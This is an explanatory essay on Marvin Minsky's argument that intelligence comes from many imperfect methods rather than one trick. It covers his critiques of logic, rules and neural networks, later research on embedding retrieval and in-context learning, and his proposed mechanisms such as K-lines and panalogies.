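# Minsky's argument that machine intelligence has no single trick and needs many methods

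## What did Minsky mean by "there is no trick"?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). For most of his career he argued that intelligence has no single principle behind it. His best-known statement of this view comes near the end of *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book of short sections on how minds might work. In section 30.8, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers that "the trick is that there is no trick." He adds that the power of intelligence comes from the diversity of a person's methods, not from any "single, perfect principle."

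Minsky wanted to explain reliability more than brilliance. People admire plays and symphonies, but he thought it more remarkable that someone can live a whole life without once putting a fork in their eye or leaving a room by the window. He explained this by arguing that people have many imperfect methods, so when one fails, another is usually available. Evolution supplied some of these methods, and each person develops more. In the end, few actions depend on any one mechanism, because they result from conflicts and negotiations among many processes.

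Minsky calls the smallest of these processes agents. An agent in his sense does some simple thing that needs no thought, and is, in the words of the book's *Prologue*, "mindless by itself". A group of agents that does a job is an agency. (An "AI agent", in present-day usage, is something else: an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions.)

Section 30.8 lists eight kinds of diversity. The plainest is that people learn many ways to reach each kind of goal. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, used the number three as an example. A child can recognise three things by touching each one and counting aloud, or by matching them one-to-one against a standard set of three. With five things the child has more options, such as seeing a two and a three, or a familiar shape like a pentagon. Each way works in some situations and not in others, and Minsky thought it foolish to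 ask which is the real meaning of the number.

People also think in several "realms". In *Common Sense* (2005), a draft chapter of his last book, Minsky works through the sentence "Charles gave Joan the book." Physically, the book moves from one hand to another. Socially, a listener may wonder whether Charles was being generous or wanted something. In the realm Minsky calls dominion, meaning control over things, Joan now has permission to use the book. A listener who makes no progress with one reading can move to another without starting again.

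As a child's skills accumulate, new levels of agencies grow to organise the old ones. Minsky named this idea Papert's principle after his collaborator, the mathematician and educator Seymour Papert. Inborn "protominds" pursue different kinds of goals in different ways. The brain still contains machinery that evolved in fish, amphibians, reptiles and earlier mammals, and adults keep something of each personality they had as children. Language and culture add methods that millions of other people worked out.

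The last kind is memory of failure. Minsky supposed that minds contain censors and suppressors, agents that block a line of thought because it has led to trouble before. A person can make do with an unreliable method by remembering how it goes wrong. In *Smart Machines* (1996), he credited Sigmund Freud with this idea of "negative expertise" and complained that computer scientists had ignored it entirely.

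As a result, a person has other options when a method fails. They can first try another method of the same sort. If that fails, a higher level of management can make a larger change of strategy. If a whole agency breaks down, an adult can fall back on earlier versions of it, which the brain keeps and which were already good enough for ordinary life when the person was younger. If those fail too, there is usually an entirely different family of agencies to try.

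This argument is incomplete. A single method that hardly ever failed would explain the forks and windows just as well, and section 30.8, which summarizes what a long book has described, doesn't rule one out. Minsky doubted that such a method exists largely because of machines he had built himself.

### Where the idea came from

The first of these machines was a neural network, a system that stores what it has learned in the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and sends out a signal if the total is large enough. The network learns when a procedure changes the weights based on results. According to MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88*, Minsky built the first simulator of such a network in 1951, in his first year as a graduate student at Princeton.

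Minsky called the machine SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. It had about four hundred vacuum tubes and forty magnetic clutches. The clutches turned potentiometers (adjustable resistors), which set the probability that a signal would pass from one simulated neuron to another. SNARC could imitate a rat learning a maze, but it took longer on harder problems and did not seem to learn some problems at all. Larger networks sometimes made matters worse. Minsky recalled that he began working "from the top down" because of these limits, starting with a problem and asking what knowledge and rules of thumb would solve it. So when he later criticised people who relied on neural networks alone, he had already tried that approach himself, very early.

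Minsky was one of the four main organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that defined AI as a field, as Mitchell recounts in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958, co-founded its AI laboratory the next year, and received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969.

In the late 1960s, Minsky, Papert and their students built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. One researcher tried to find the edges of each block and piece them together, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others turned out to be decoration on a block's surface. Another tried to pick out whole surfaces by texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. The robot did better when it could also use knowledge of what kinds of objects it was likely to see. Singh (2003), in *Examining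 the Society of Mind*, traces Minsky's theory to this project. He contrasts the theory with the usual view of the time, citing a 1962 remark by the AI pioneer Allen Newell that a problem solver should be "a single personality" wandering over a network of goals.

The robot is good evidence that the vision methods of the 1960s failed when used alone, but weaker evidence for combining them. Minsky wrote that a variety of methods made the robot more robust, though neither it nor its descendants were ever really reliable.

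### Search, learning and representation

Search, one of the technical ideas in Minsky's argument, means trying possible solutions until one passes a test. In section 7.3 of *The Society of Mind*, *The Puzzle Principle*, he imagines a program that must bridge a stream with boards and nails. One part of the program generates every possible arrangement of the materials, however senseless, and the other checks whether the arrangement spans the stream. This works without anyone knowing how to build a bridge, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly. If there are a thousand ways to attach two boards, there may be a million ways to connect three and a billion ways to connect four. The numbers are even larger for games. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky estimated that a full search of checkers would involve about $10^{40}$ move choices and a full search of chess about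 $10^{120}$. He reckoned that a computer made of every particle in the galaxy could not finish the chess search in any reasonable time.

A search goes faster if partial success can guide it, and the simplest way to do this is hill-climbing. Suppose a machine has $n$ adjustable settings and a score $E(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that measures how well it does. The procedure changes each setting slightly, measures the effect on the score, moves all the settings in the direction that raises the score, and repeats until the score stops rising. Twenty settings of ten values each have $10^{20}$ combinations, but each step needs only about twenty trials.

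Hill-climbing can get stuck on a small peak. Minsky worried more about what he called the mesa phenomenon, in which almost all small changes make no difference and a few make an enormous one, leaving no slope to follow. He doubted that hill-climbing, or any other single simple mechanism, would yield an efficient and general problem solver. His doubt still matters because present-day neural networks learn by a form of hill-climbing, adjusting their weights to reduce a measure of error.

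Learning, in general, is change in a system's behaviour that depends usefully on its past experience. Not every AI program learns. Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols and rules that people can read, and in its early decades people also wrote most of the rules. Daniel Bobrow's 1960s program STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English. It treated "is" as usually meaning "equals", and words like "age" and "old" as standing for numbers in equations, without representing time. A couple of hundred such facts were enough for it to solve some problems correctly.

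STUDENT held its knowledge as rules about words, and SNARC held its knowledge in the positions of its potentiometers. A representation is the form in which a system holds its knowledge. The choice of representation matters because each one makes some operations easy and others hard. For example, a street map and a list of directions can hold the same route, but the map is much more useful for finding another way when a road is closed.

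### Three claims

"There is no trick" can mean that human minds consist of many mechanisms, that engineers must build a capable machine from many mechanisms, or that the field of AI should not bet on one method. Minsky held all three views and tended to move between them without saying so, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Minsky based the claim about minds on anatomy. The index of any large neuroscience textbook, he wrote in *Smart Machines*, lists many hundreds of brain parts that do different things, and a mind that ran on a few principles would not need so many. He called the brain a collection of kludges, an engineer's word for makeshift repairs. However, his explanation of how the brain got that way weakens the inference from minds to machines. Evolution could not redesign old parts that the animal still depended on, so it added new parts to correct them. An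 engineer can start again, so a newly designed machine could run on one method even if the brain is a patchwork for historical reasons.

The claim about machines could also be true even if the claim about minds is false. Neuroscientists might find that one learning procedure operates throughout the brain. Engineers might still need several kinds of parts, because their hardware differs from the brain or because they want machines to do things that brains do badly, such as multiplying fifty-digit numbers accurately.

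The claim about research doesn't depend on either of the others. Suppose exactly one method is sufficient for intelligence, and five candidates are equally likely to be it. A field that puts everyone on one candidate has an 80% chance of picking the wrong one, so it should spread its researchers out, even though a single trick exists. The claim about research also doesn't follow from the claim about machines. A capable machine might need ten mechanisms, and it could still be right to put most researchers on one of them for a decade if slow progress on that one was delaying the other nine.

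The word "build" is also ambiguous. Engineers can design separate parts and join them, or train one large system and find that different methods have formed inside it. Minsky (1992), in *Future of AI Technology*, wrote that versatile machines are possible "only by using several different kinds of representations in the same system". Taken literally, that leaves open how the representations get there. He expected designers to choose the parts and their connections, and let learning fill in the details.

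### The texts in order

Minsky returned to the idea for almost fifty years, and the emphasis moved between the three claims.

- 1961: in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* he writes that an intelligent machine will "probably" require a variety of mechanisms in hierarchies. This is the claim about machines, as a guess.
- 1986: *The Society of Mind* turns the guess into a theory of human minds.
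- 1990: Minsky, in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, argues that symbolic systems and neural networks each lack what the other has.
- 1992: *Future of AI Technology* tells students to ask first what kind of reasoning a problem needs, and only then which representations to combine.
- 2004: after a two-day symposium on machine common sense in the US Virgin Islands, he and two colleagues call for designs that join several ways to represent, infer and learn.
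- 2006: *The Emotion Machine*, his last book, describes the mind as a set of resources that different problems switch on in different combinations.
- 2008: Minsky, in the lecture handout *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, gives the advice "Use multiple ways to do each thing!", sketches the critics and selectors that would choose among them, and blames slow progress since about 1980 on researchers who each kept to a single approach.

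### What he did not deny

Minsky knew that one computer can run every method, although some objections to him assume he denied it. A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that takes a description of any other computing machine as part of its input and simulates that machine step by step. Princeton's *Universality*, a course page, credits Minsky with finding a very small one in 1962, with only seven internal states and four symbols. In his textbook on computation, in a passage that Elsberry quotes in *Small Universal Turing Machines*, he called the universal machine "a completely general instruction-obeying mechanism". Since the same computer can run both a theorem prover and a neural network, the diversity he thought necessary has to lie in the programs.

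Minsky also accepted the puzzle principle, that blind trial and error can in theory solve any problem whose solution a machine can recognise. But he objected that it would take inconceivably long.

Minsky did not rule out general theory altogether. He wrote in 1992 that the job of AI was to find "unified theories" about how to combine theories that are not themselves unified. A critic could reply that a good theory of combination would then be the trick. Minsky had partly answered this ten years earlier, when he remarked that nobody had found, or expected to find, a completely general way to pick the best method every time. So whatever combines the methods must presumably rely on partial knowledge of which ones suit which problems.

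Evolution is one search process, and it produced every mechanism on Minsky's list. Minsky's most important concession, made in 1990, was that one huge network could in principle learn to do everything a brain does, since brains themselves came out of "one great learning-search". He objected to the amount of search required, which for evolution had meant a billion years and octillions of lives. His claim about machines therefore depends partly on how much computation engineers can devote to search, which is vastly more now than it was in 1990.

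## Why did he think every single method fails somewhere?

Minsky gave his fullest answer in his 1990 essay on symbolic and connectionist AI, which *AI Magazine* reprinted the next year. ("Connectionist" is the older word for work on neural networks.) Neural networks had recently come back into fashion, and the popular press and many researchers treated them as a rival to symbolic AI. In *One AI or Many*, Papert (1988) described a field split into camps, each looking for one kind of mechanism to explain all intelligence. Allen Newell, for example, believed he was close to showing that all knowledge can take the form of if-then rules.

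Minsky called the choice between the symbolic and connectionist camps "simply a wrong question." In the 1960s and 1970s, when students asked him which representation was best, he used to say that nobody knew yet. By 1990 he was telling them that really hard problems need several. His main reason was that any way of representing knowledge determines which things a machine will treat as alike, but which similarities are useful depends on what the machine is trying to do. No single representation will suit every goal.

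### Similarity depends on the goal

A machine with millions of pieces of knowledge can't try them all on every problem, so it has to find the few that are relevant. Most techniques do this by looking for something similar to the current problem or to something that worked before. If an attempt goes well, the program tries something like it; otherwise, it tries something different. But a program can compare things only as it represents them, so whoever chooses the representation also decides what counts as similar, perhaps without noticing.

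A common choice is to describe each thing by a list of numbers, one for each property, and to measure the distance between two things $x$ and $y$ by adding up the squares of the differences:

$$d(x,y)^2 = \sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2$$

Things a short distance apart count as similar. The result depends on which properties the designer listed, and even on the units. Recording weight in grams instead of kilograms makes every difference in weight a thousand times larger, so weight then dominates the comparison.

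Minsky used armchairs to show why the goal matters. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good for sitting in, but they may differ greatly in weight, cost or fragility. Someone who has to carry one up three flights of stairs will not think of them as similar. A program that represents only their shapes will treat them as interchangeable for every purpose. Minsky wrote that the further a feature lies from the "surface" of a representation, the harder it is to use. So a representation suited to one goal will make the features that matter for another goal hard to use.

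He added that a machine with only one scheme has "no way to recover from failure." If its only measure of similarity groups the wrong things together, searching longer will mostly turn up more wrong matches.

Minsky thought this applied equally to machines that learn. Many connectionists wanted networks with as little built-in structure as possible, so that one design could learn anything. He replied that even a seemingly neutral design assumes something about which things are similar. Mathematicians later made this idea precise.

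### An example from logic

Minsky's neatest example uses four statements, A, B, C and D, each of which is either true or false. Writing AB for "A and B" and $\lor$ for "or", he compared three formulas:

$$A \lor B \lor C \lor D$$
$$AB \lor AC \lor AD \lor BC \lor BD \lor CD$$
$$ABC \lor ABD \lor ACD \lor BCD$$

The three formulas have four, six and four terms, and share none. A program that measures similarity by counting shared terms will find that they have nothing in common. If it compares their lengths instead, it will pair the first with the third. But the first formula means "at least one of the four is true", the second "at least two", and the third "at least three". Minsky suggested writing them as S(1), S(2) and S(3), which makes their relation obvious. This notation also saves much more space as the number of statements grows. In the old notation, "at least ten of these twenty statements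 are true" takes 184,756 terms, and in the new one it is still S(10).

The new notation is limited too. It can describe only conditions that depend on how many statements are true, so it can't express "A, or else both B and C". With four statements there are 65,536 possible conditions, and only 32 of them depend on the count alone. Changing the notation made a few formulas much easier to compare but didn't help with the rest.

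As Minsky knew, though, most of the remaining conditions are of no interest to anyone. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, a summary of his research for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) recalled Claude Shannon's proof that the circuits needed to compute such conditions generally grow exponentially with the number of statements. Engineers rarely run into this growth. Minsky supposed that the conditions people care about are always built up from simpler ones. This weakens his case a little, because a single representation might then do well on all the useful problems while failing on a vast number of useless ones.

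### Logic and rules

*Knowledge needs Multiple Representations*, a draft section of *The Emotion Machine*, contains a mock debate in which a mathematician recommends logic. Four other specialists each criticize the previous proposal and make a new one, and then the mathematician recommends logic again. Minsky thought most of the complaints were fair. In the 1990 essay he explained what was wrong with each of the main methods.

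Minsky granted that logic is unambiguous and that mathematicians have developed a lot of theory about it, but he objected that a logical rule applies only to cases that fit its conditions exactly. A rule about cups doesn't cover a jam jar, even though a thirsty person would drink from one. Logical rules also allow no exceptions, so a program told that all birds fly will conclude that penguins fly.

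Minsky wrote that statements of the form "for all X, P(X)" are safe in mathematics because mathematicians define the world they are talking about. Outside mathematics, he read them as shorthand for a much weaker claim, that in the present context, assuming P about a thing is likely to help with certain goals, provided one also uses other suitable kinds of reasoning. The shorthand leaves out the context and the goals.

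Some of this criticism was unfair even in 1990. Logicians had already designed logics in which exceptions override general rules, so Minsky's complaint applies to classical logic but not to all logic. He also argued that first-order logic, the standard kind, prevents a program from describing what its own knowledge is for, because it does not allow general statements about properties. But a programmer can get around this by treating statements as objects and making statements about them, though the result is often clumsy.

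If-then rules had been more successful in practice, and a typical commercial system had a few hundred of them. When a situation came up that no rule covered, the programmer added another rule. This usually worked well at first, but each new rule was more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. "Stop at a red light" and "make way for an ambulance" are both sensible rules, but a driver may have to break one to follow the other. A hundred rules make 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and a thousand make 499,500.

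If no rule fits exactly, the program can use the one that fits most closely, but someone then has to define "closely", which raises the problem of similarity again. If several rules fit and disagree, Minsky suggested ignoring all of them and consulting some other agency, perhaps one that remembers what worked in similar situations. That may be good advice, but it means adding a different kind of system to the rules.

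### Neural networks

In 1988 Minsky credited neural networks with simple learning procedures, useful generalisations, speed, and resistance to noise and damage. They were good at recognising patterns from large numbers of small clues, which logical programs did very badly. But he objected to homogeneous networks, which have dense connections throughout and no division into specialised parts.

Minsky pointed out that a homogeneous network can hardly do more than one high-level thing at once, even though all its units work at the same time, which connectionists were proud of. He quoted an argument, known as the parallel paradox, that he and Papert had made in a new epilogue to *Perceptrons*, their book on the limits of simple networks. Suppose a task has two unrelated parts. To work on both at once without confusing them, the network has to divide into separate halves. If each part has two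 subtasks, each subtask gets a quarter of the network. After ten rounds of division, each of the 1,024 pieces has less than a thousandth of the original resources. If the network doesn't divide, the tasks use the same units and usually interfere with one another.

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) worked out part of this mathematically in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*. They treated a task as a link from one kind of input to one kind of output. For example, naming the ink colour of a printed word links colour to speech, and reading the word aloud links spelling to speech. These two tasks clash because they need the same output. Tasks can also clash indirectly. Pressing a key to identify a printed word shares neither its input nor its output with naming the ink colour. But looking at the word tends to set off reading it aloud, which interferes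 with naming the colour.

On this account, the number of tasks a network can do at once is the size of the largest set of tasks with no clashes of either kind. Petri and colleagues trained 480 small networks on sets of 4 to 30 tasks, and this number almost perfectly matched how many tasks each network could do at once with 90% accuracy. They also showed that if a network has no control over which tasks come up together, the expected number it can do at once grows much more slowly than the network does. Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, had already proved that every such network has a trade-off between multitasking and the density of its connections.

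So the paradox describes a real limitation, at least in small networks. It is less clear whether this limitation outweighs the benefits of sharing. Minsky thought sharing helped at first but made later improvement harder. In the 1988 report he imagined an animal with a gene whose product comes to serve both the heart and the brain. After that, almost any change that improves the heart will harm the brain, and evolution gets stuck until an accident duplicates the gene and the two copies can change separately. But *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes research in which sharing representations between tasks made networks learn faster and generalise better. A designer might well accept a machine that does one thing at a time if it learns everything sooner. It is also easy to copy a trained network and run the two side by side. Minsky said that ordinary computers have similar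 limits and that the only answer is more hardware.

He also thought these networks had too little short-term memory. To understand "the key that the man who fixed the roof lost", a listener has to remember the key while working out which man is meant, then return to the key. If a network uses the same units for the inner and outer parts of the phrase, one will overwrite the other unless the network can store the unfinished part. It needs the same kind of storage to try one possible solution, abandon it and return to where it started. Minsky thought adding memory would easily fix this, and later designs did add it.

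Minsky considered opacity the most serious problem. A unit in a network adds up its inputs, and the inputs can't be recovered from the sum. Seven might be three plus four or five plus two. Because a network's knowledge is spread over many such sums, the rest of the machine can use the network's answers but not the reasoning behind them. This makes it hard to tell which piece of knowledge caused a wrong answer, or to take one idea out of the network and use it to build another. Minsky therefore expected these networks to reach "intellectual dead ends". He also expected that if one network learned several very different tasks, they would interfere with each other more as the network grew. He added that "only the future will tell", and very large networks have since gone much further than he expected.

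Minsky noted that logical formulas can be just as opaque, so opacity is not a good reason to prefer symbols in general, and he didn't claim that it was. The six-term formula above doesn't show that it is about counting, much as a sum doesn't show the numbers that were added. He also suspected that brains have never solved this problem. He thought that parts of the brain have little access to what happens inside other parts, so they make rough models of one another by observing their outputs, "like miniature scientists."

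### The causal diversity matrix

If every method has weaknesses, it would help to know in advance which method suits which problem. In 1992 Minsky gave students a rough guide, which he later called the causal diversity matrix. It sorts problems by how many causes affect the outcome and how large an effect each has. The table shows the methods he placed in each cell, with an example problem for each. The examples about image texture and program checking come from the account of the Virgin Islands symposium that he and two colleagues published in 2004. The others are only illustrations.

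| | Few causes | A moderate number | Many causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects | Looking up the answer in a table: converting a shoe size | Linear and statistical methods: estimating a household's electricity use | Neural networks and fuzzy logic (in which statements can be partly true): telling skin from cloud in an image |
| Medium effects | Logic: a seating puzzle with four guests | Symbolic programs that use rules of thumb ("Classical AI"): solving an integral | Common-sense knowledge and analogy: guessing why a guest left a party early |
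| Large effects | Symbolic rules: checking that a computer program is correct | Reasoning from past cases and explanations: settling a legal dispute | No method; reformulate the problem: forecasting one town's weather on a day next year |

A program can recognise the texture of skin in a picture only by adding up evidence from all the dots, because no single dot matters much. Adding up evidence is a poor way to check software, where one wrong bit can change everything. For problems in the bottom right corner, Minsky advised describing the problem differently. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next December, but it is easy to estimate how much rain Oslo gets in a typical December.

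The three men admitted in 2004 that many techniques had already worked well outside their cells. Their example was parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Statistical programs had done well at it, although rules used to be the norm and parsing looks like a job for them. The meaning of "I saw the man with the telescope", for example, depends on who has the telescope. A statistical program can count how often words occur together in a large collection of text and use many such small clues to choose a structure.

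They called the matrix a first draft, and some of the methods had moved since 1992. Reasoning from past cases was now for problems with a moderate number of causes that each had a modest effect. A more basic problem is that the number of causes depends partly on how someone describes the situation. "At least two of A, B, C and D" can be written as six pairs of statements or as a single count. Parsing can involve a few decisive rules or thousands of weak clues. The advice to reformulate intractable problems depends on this. So a person has to choose a representation before they can place a problem in the matrix, although Minsky wanted the matrix to help them choose one. And if a method can find good representations by itself, it can move problems from one cell to another without using the matrix.

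### Several methods or a better one?

Minsky gave good reasons to think that logic, rules and neural networks, as they stood in 1990, each failed at something. But it doesn't follow that a machine needs all of them. In 1900, every powered aeroplane built so far had failed, and people needed a better aeroplane rather than a combination of the existing ones.

The argument about similarity is stronger because it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. If a machine always measures similarity in the same way, it has to treat the two armchairs either as alike or as different, and it will be wrong about either sitting or carrying. But a machine could also let its measure depend on the goal $g$:

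$$d_g(x,y)^2 = \sum_i w_i(g)\,(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $w_i(g)$ is how much property $i$ matters for goal $g$. A chair's weight hardly matters when the goal is to sit down, but it matters a lot when the goal is to carry the chair upstairs. Suppose one learning procedure could find suitable values for every goal. Minsky could accurately describe the result as many measures of similarity with something to choose among them, but an opponent could just as accurately call it a single method that he had overlooked. The argument rules out a machine with one fixed measure of similarity, but not a single learner that acquires many.

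Search engines are a useful test, because many of them do use one fixed measure. An embedding model turns each document into a list of $d$ numbers, turns the user's query into another such list, and returns the documents whose lists are closest to it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what this can do. Suppose there are $n$ documents, and for every possible set of $k$ documents some query should return exactly that set, with scores at least $2\gamma$ above all the others. Then

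$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of sets. The proof shows that queries for different sets must lie at least a certain distance apart, and that only a limited number of them fit in $d$ dimensions. With a million documents, sets of 1,000 and $\gamma = 0.1$, each list needs at least 3,296 numbers, and the largest embeddings in research use about 4,096. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a related proof that with more than $d+1$ documents, no arrangement of them lets queries pick out every possible set.

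Weller and colleagues then built a simple test. It has 50,000 short documents listing things that people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The embedding models had trouble getting even 20% of the correct documents into their first hundred results, while an old method that matches keywords scored nearly 100%. In another version, with only 46 documents, the researchers replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Keyword search then lost more than 89% of its score, and one of the embedding models lost about 39%.

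So far the results fit Minsky's argument, since each method fails where the other does better. But the researchers also gave the original 46 documents and all 1,000 questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, and it answered every question correctly, so in this case a better method was enough. On the same questions, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct documents. The theorem explains only part of that failure, since 46 documents can in principle fit into 12 dimensions and the embedding models had many more. Having a language model read millions of documents for every query would cost far too much, so engineers usually let a fast method pick out candidates and a slower one rank them. This is also a reason to combine methods, but one based on cost.

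Minsky also assumed that a trained network would need a complete change of weights before it could use a different measure of similarity. That is no longer true. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models text that used familiar words in unfamiliar roles. For example, a sequence of unrelated words might follow a path across a grid, so that each word was followed by one of its neighbours on the grid. With enough of this text, the models' internal representations of the words came to match the grid, although the weights stayed the same. Words with a strong order of their own, such as the days of the week, mostly kept it, and the new arrangement appeared only faintly alongside.

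However, the models may not be able to do much with the new arrangement. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the experiment with four models whose weights are public. They then showed each model a few examples of a rule, such as "go to the word two squares down", and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of sixteen words the models were right about 40% of the time, and they generally did worse on larger grids. Some scored over 75% when the researchers wrote out the position of every word, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The best commercial models of the time, which reason in writing before they answer, had some success but were not reliable. Writing out the steps arguably gives a model a second representation, in words, alongside the numerical one.

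Several representations can be useful even when none of them fails. *Knowledge needs Multiple Representations* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that every good theoretical physicist knows six or seven ways to represent exactly the same physics. Each may suggest different guesses about what to try next. This is good support for using many representations, but it isn't evidence against a single learner, because physicists learn all of them with one brain. In 1990, Minsky hoped that researchers would design networks that could learn various ways to represent knowledge.

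His point about recovery also holds, with some conditions. Suppose a machine's only method fails on 10% of problems, and its designers add another that also fails on 10%. If the failures are unrelated, both methods will fail on only 1% of problems, but if both fail on the same problems, the second is useless. A single new method that fails on 0.5% would be better than the pair. The machine also has to detect its failure before it can switch methods, and this is often the hard part. For example, a keyword search may miss every document about spectacles and still return a full page of results.

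## How could many methods work together in one mind?

A machine with several methods has to detect when one has failed and switch to another. It also has to keep what it has worked out so far, even if the new method represents knowledge differently. Minsky proposed mechanisms for this in *The Society of Mind* and added a scheme for choosing among methods in *The Emotion Machine*. He described nearly all of them in prose, without a working program, so they are best read as hypotheses.

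### Agents and agencies

The main example in *The Society of Mind* is a child stacking blocks. Minsky imagines an agent called Builder that only switches on other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add uses Find, Get and Put, which use still simpler agents that see, grasp, move and let go, and none of these agents contains a concept of a tower.

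Builder knows how to build towers when seen from outside, but its inner workings are those of a switch. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* uses "agency" for parts considered only by what they accomplish as a unit, so the same machinery can be an agent in one explanation and an agency in another. Singh adds that each agent may work by a different kind of process, with its own way of representing things. This is how the theory includes a variety of methods.

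Combining many methods also creates a problem of communication. In the 1970s, some of Minsky's colleagues were designing programs whose parts cooperated by sending each other messages. Minsky and Papert thought that most agents would be too simple to understand such messages. People can translate between French and German because both languages have words for thousands of the same things, but an agent that deals only with the strength of a grip has almost nothing in common with one that deals only with colour.

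Minsky proposed that agents mostly switch each other on, and learn from experience which switches help. For agents with no direct connection, he borrowed an idea from the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. Several agencies share a bundle of wires that have no meaning at first. An agency signals an idea by turning on a particular random set of wires, and the other agencies gradually learn what usually follows. With 100 wires and 10 for each idea, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. If three ideas are active at once, the chance that all ten wires of a particular fourth idea are on by accident is less than one in a million. If ten ideas are active, the chance of this happening for another idea is about one in a hundred. A fairly small bundle can therefore carry several ideas at a time, but not many.

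One agency can also use another without understanding how it works. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalls getting sleepy over a problem and imagining that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. Anger kept him working for a while, although Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. On Minsky's account, the agency responsible for work could not turn off sleep directly, but it could produce a fantasy that set off anger, and anger held back sleep.

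When two agents disagree, a manager could average their proposals, but this often gives a useless result. If one agent would put the last block on the left tower and another on the right, the average is to drop it on the floor between them. Minsky thought a manager should take the conflict as a sign that it needs a third agent with a different view of the problem. That agent might treat the two towers as the ends of a bridge and lay the block across both.

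### Remembering successes and failures

The most common agent in the theory is the K-line, short for "knowledge-line". A K-line switches on other agents that were active during an earlier success. In *Resourcefulness*, another draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) explains this with an analogy from his student Kenneth Haase. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will have a red mark, and next time you can pick up all the red tools. Other jobs get other colours, and some tools end up with several.

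A K-line therefore brings back a way of working, which is more useful than a stored solution. A solution helps only with very similar problems, but the tools that produced it may help with many others. Minsky also explained how K-lines could lead to new ways of working. A new problem may activate several K-lines at once, and some of the agents they switch on will conflict. Some of these agents then shut others down, which leaves the mind in a state it has never been in before. If that state works, a new K-line can record it.

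However, the red paint also marks a tool that made the bicycle worse. Minsky used the term "credit assignment" for working out what deserves credit for a success. If a child first manages to fill a cup with a spoon while frowning, something has to stop her from learning that frowning helps to fill cups. Newell had pointed out in the 1950s that a win or a loss contains too little information to teach a program much about a whole game. The result carries at most one bit, and the player may have made forty decisions. Newell's remedy was to divide the goal into subgoals and learn from each one.

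Minsky went further and wanted to credit the earlier choice that led to the winning strategy, such as the decision to divide the problem in a certain way. Each lesson would then apply more widely. But he admitted that it's often harder to find out why a solution worked than to find the solution, and he left the procedure for finding out why to future research.

A mind also needs to remember what has failed. A suppressor stops a harmful action just before it happens, while a censor acts earlier and stops the thoughts that usually lead to it. A suppressor makes a child pull her hand back from a hot kettle, and a censor keeps her from thinking of touching it. Censors save time, but people can't easily see them at work because nothing happens. Minsky suspected that this knowledge of what not to do might make up most of what people know. *A Minsky Bibliography*, an annotated list of his papers,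 suggests in its note on his 1994 article *Negative Expertise* that even beauty, humour and decisiveness may depend on it.

A censor also has a drawback that a suppressor lacks. If it blocks a good idea by mistake, the person never tries the idea and never finds out about the mistake. Minsky made a similar point about mathematical discovery when he wrote that people have to turn off enough of their internal critics to avoid rejecting too many ideas.

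### Switching without starting again

Minsky thought that people change methods constantly, and too quickly to start over each time. One of his examples was judging how far away a cup is. A person can compare its apparent size with their hand, notice what it overlaps, use the difference between the images in their two eyes, or remember where they put it down. Each method sometimes fails. Quite a few people can't combine the images from their two eyes, and another method, focusing the eye, works only for nearby things. But people hardly ever walk into doors, because when one method fails they can use another.

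Minsky's explanation was the "panalogy", short for "parallel analogy", a structure that links the matching parts of several representations. In his account, each reading of the sentence "Charles gave Joan the book" has a source, something that passes from it, and a destination. The source is Charles's hand in the physical realm, a person with motives in the social realm, and the previous holder of the book in the realm of dominion. These three versions of Charles share one slot, so a listener who gives up on the physical reading already has the other readings filled in.

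The links also reduce the need for agencies to send each other messages. In *The Society of Mind*, a change to one representation automatically changes the others linked to it. If Joan returns the book on Monday, the book's location changes, a favour ends, and Joan loses permission to use the book.

Minsky thought that vision works in a similar way. Someone who enters a room expects it to have four walls and stores each thing they see in a fixed place in that framework. When they turn round, they aren't surprised to see the door they came in by. The framework saves them from recognising everything again at each step, but it also causes accidents when somebody moves a chair.

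In 2004, Minsky, Singh and the philosopher Aaron Sloman applied the idea to a child who wants a block. The child uses spatial reasoning to work out that the block is out of reach, then considers whether a playmate could pass it. When the playmate takes the block for himself, the child uses economic reasoning and thinks of offering him a block that the child doesn't need. At each impasse, the next kind of reasoning can take over at once because it has been running in parallel and its representation is ready.

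The proposal doesn't settle the hard question of how a mind knows which parts correspond. Minsky's partial answer was that people rarely make an idea from nothing, but usually copy an old structure and alter it, so the copy inherits the links. He accepted that this would make people constantly mistake new things for old ones. He thought the mistakes were worth it, since people couldn't use a new chair if it didn't remind them of other chairs. But he gave no procedure for telling a helpful analogy from a misleading one.

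### Critics and selectors

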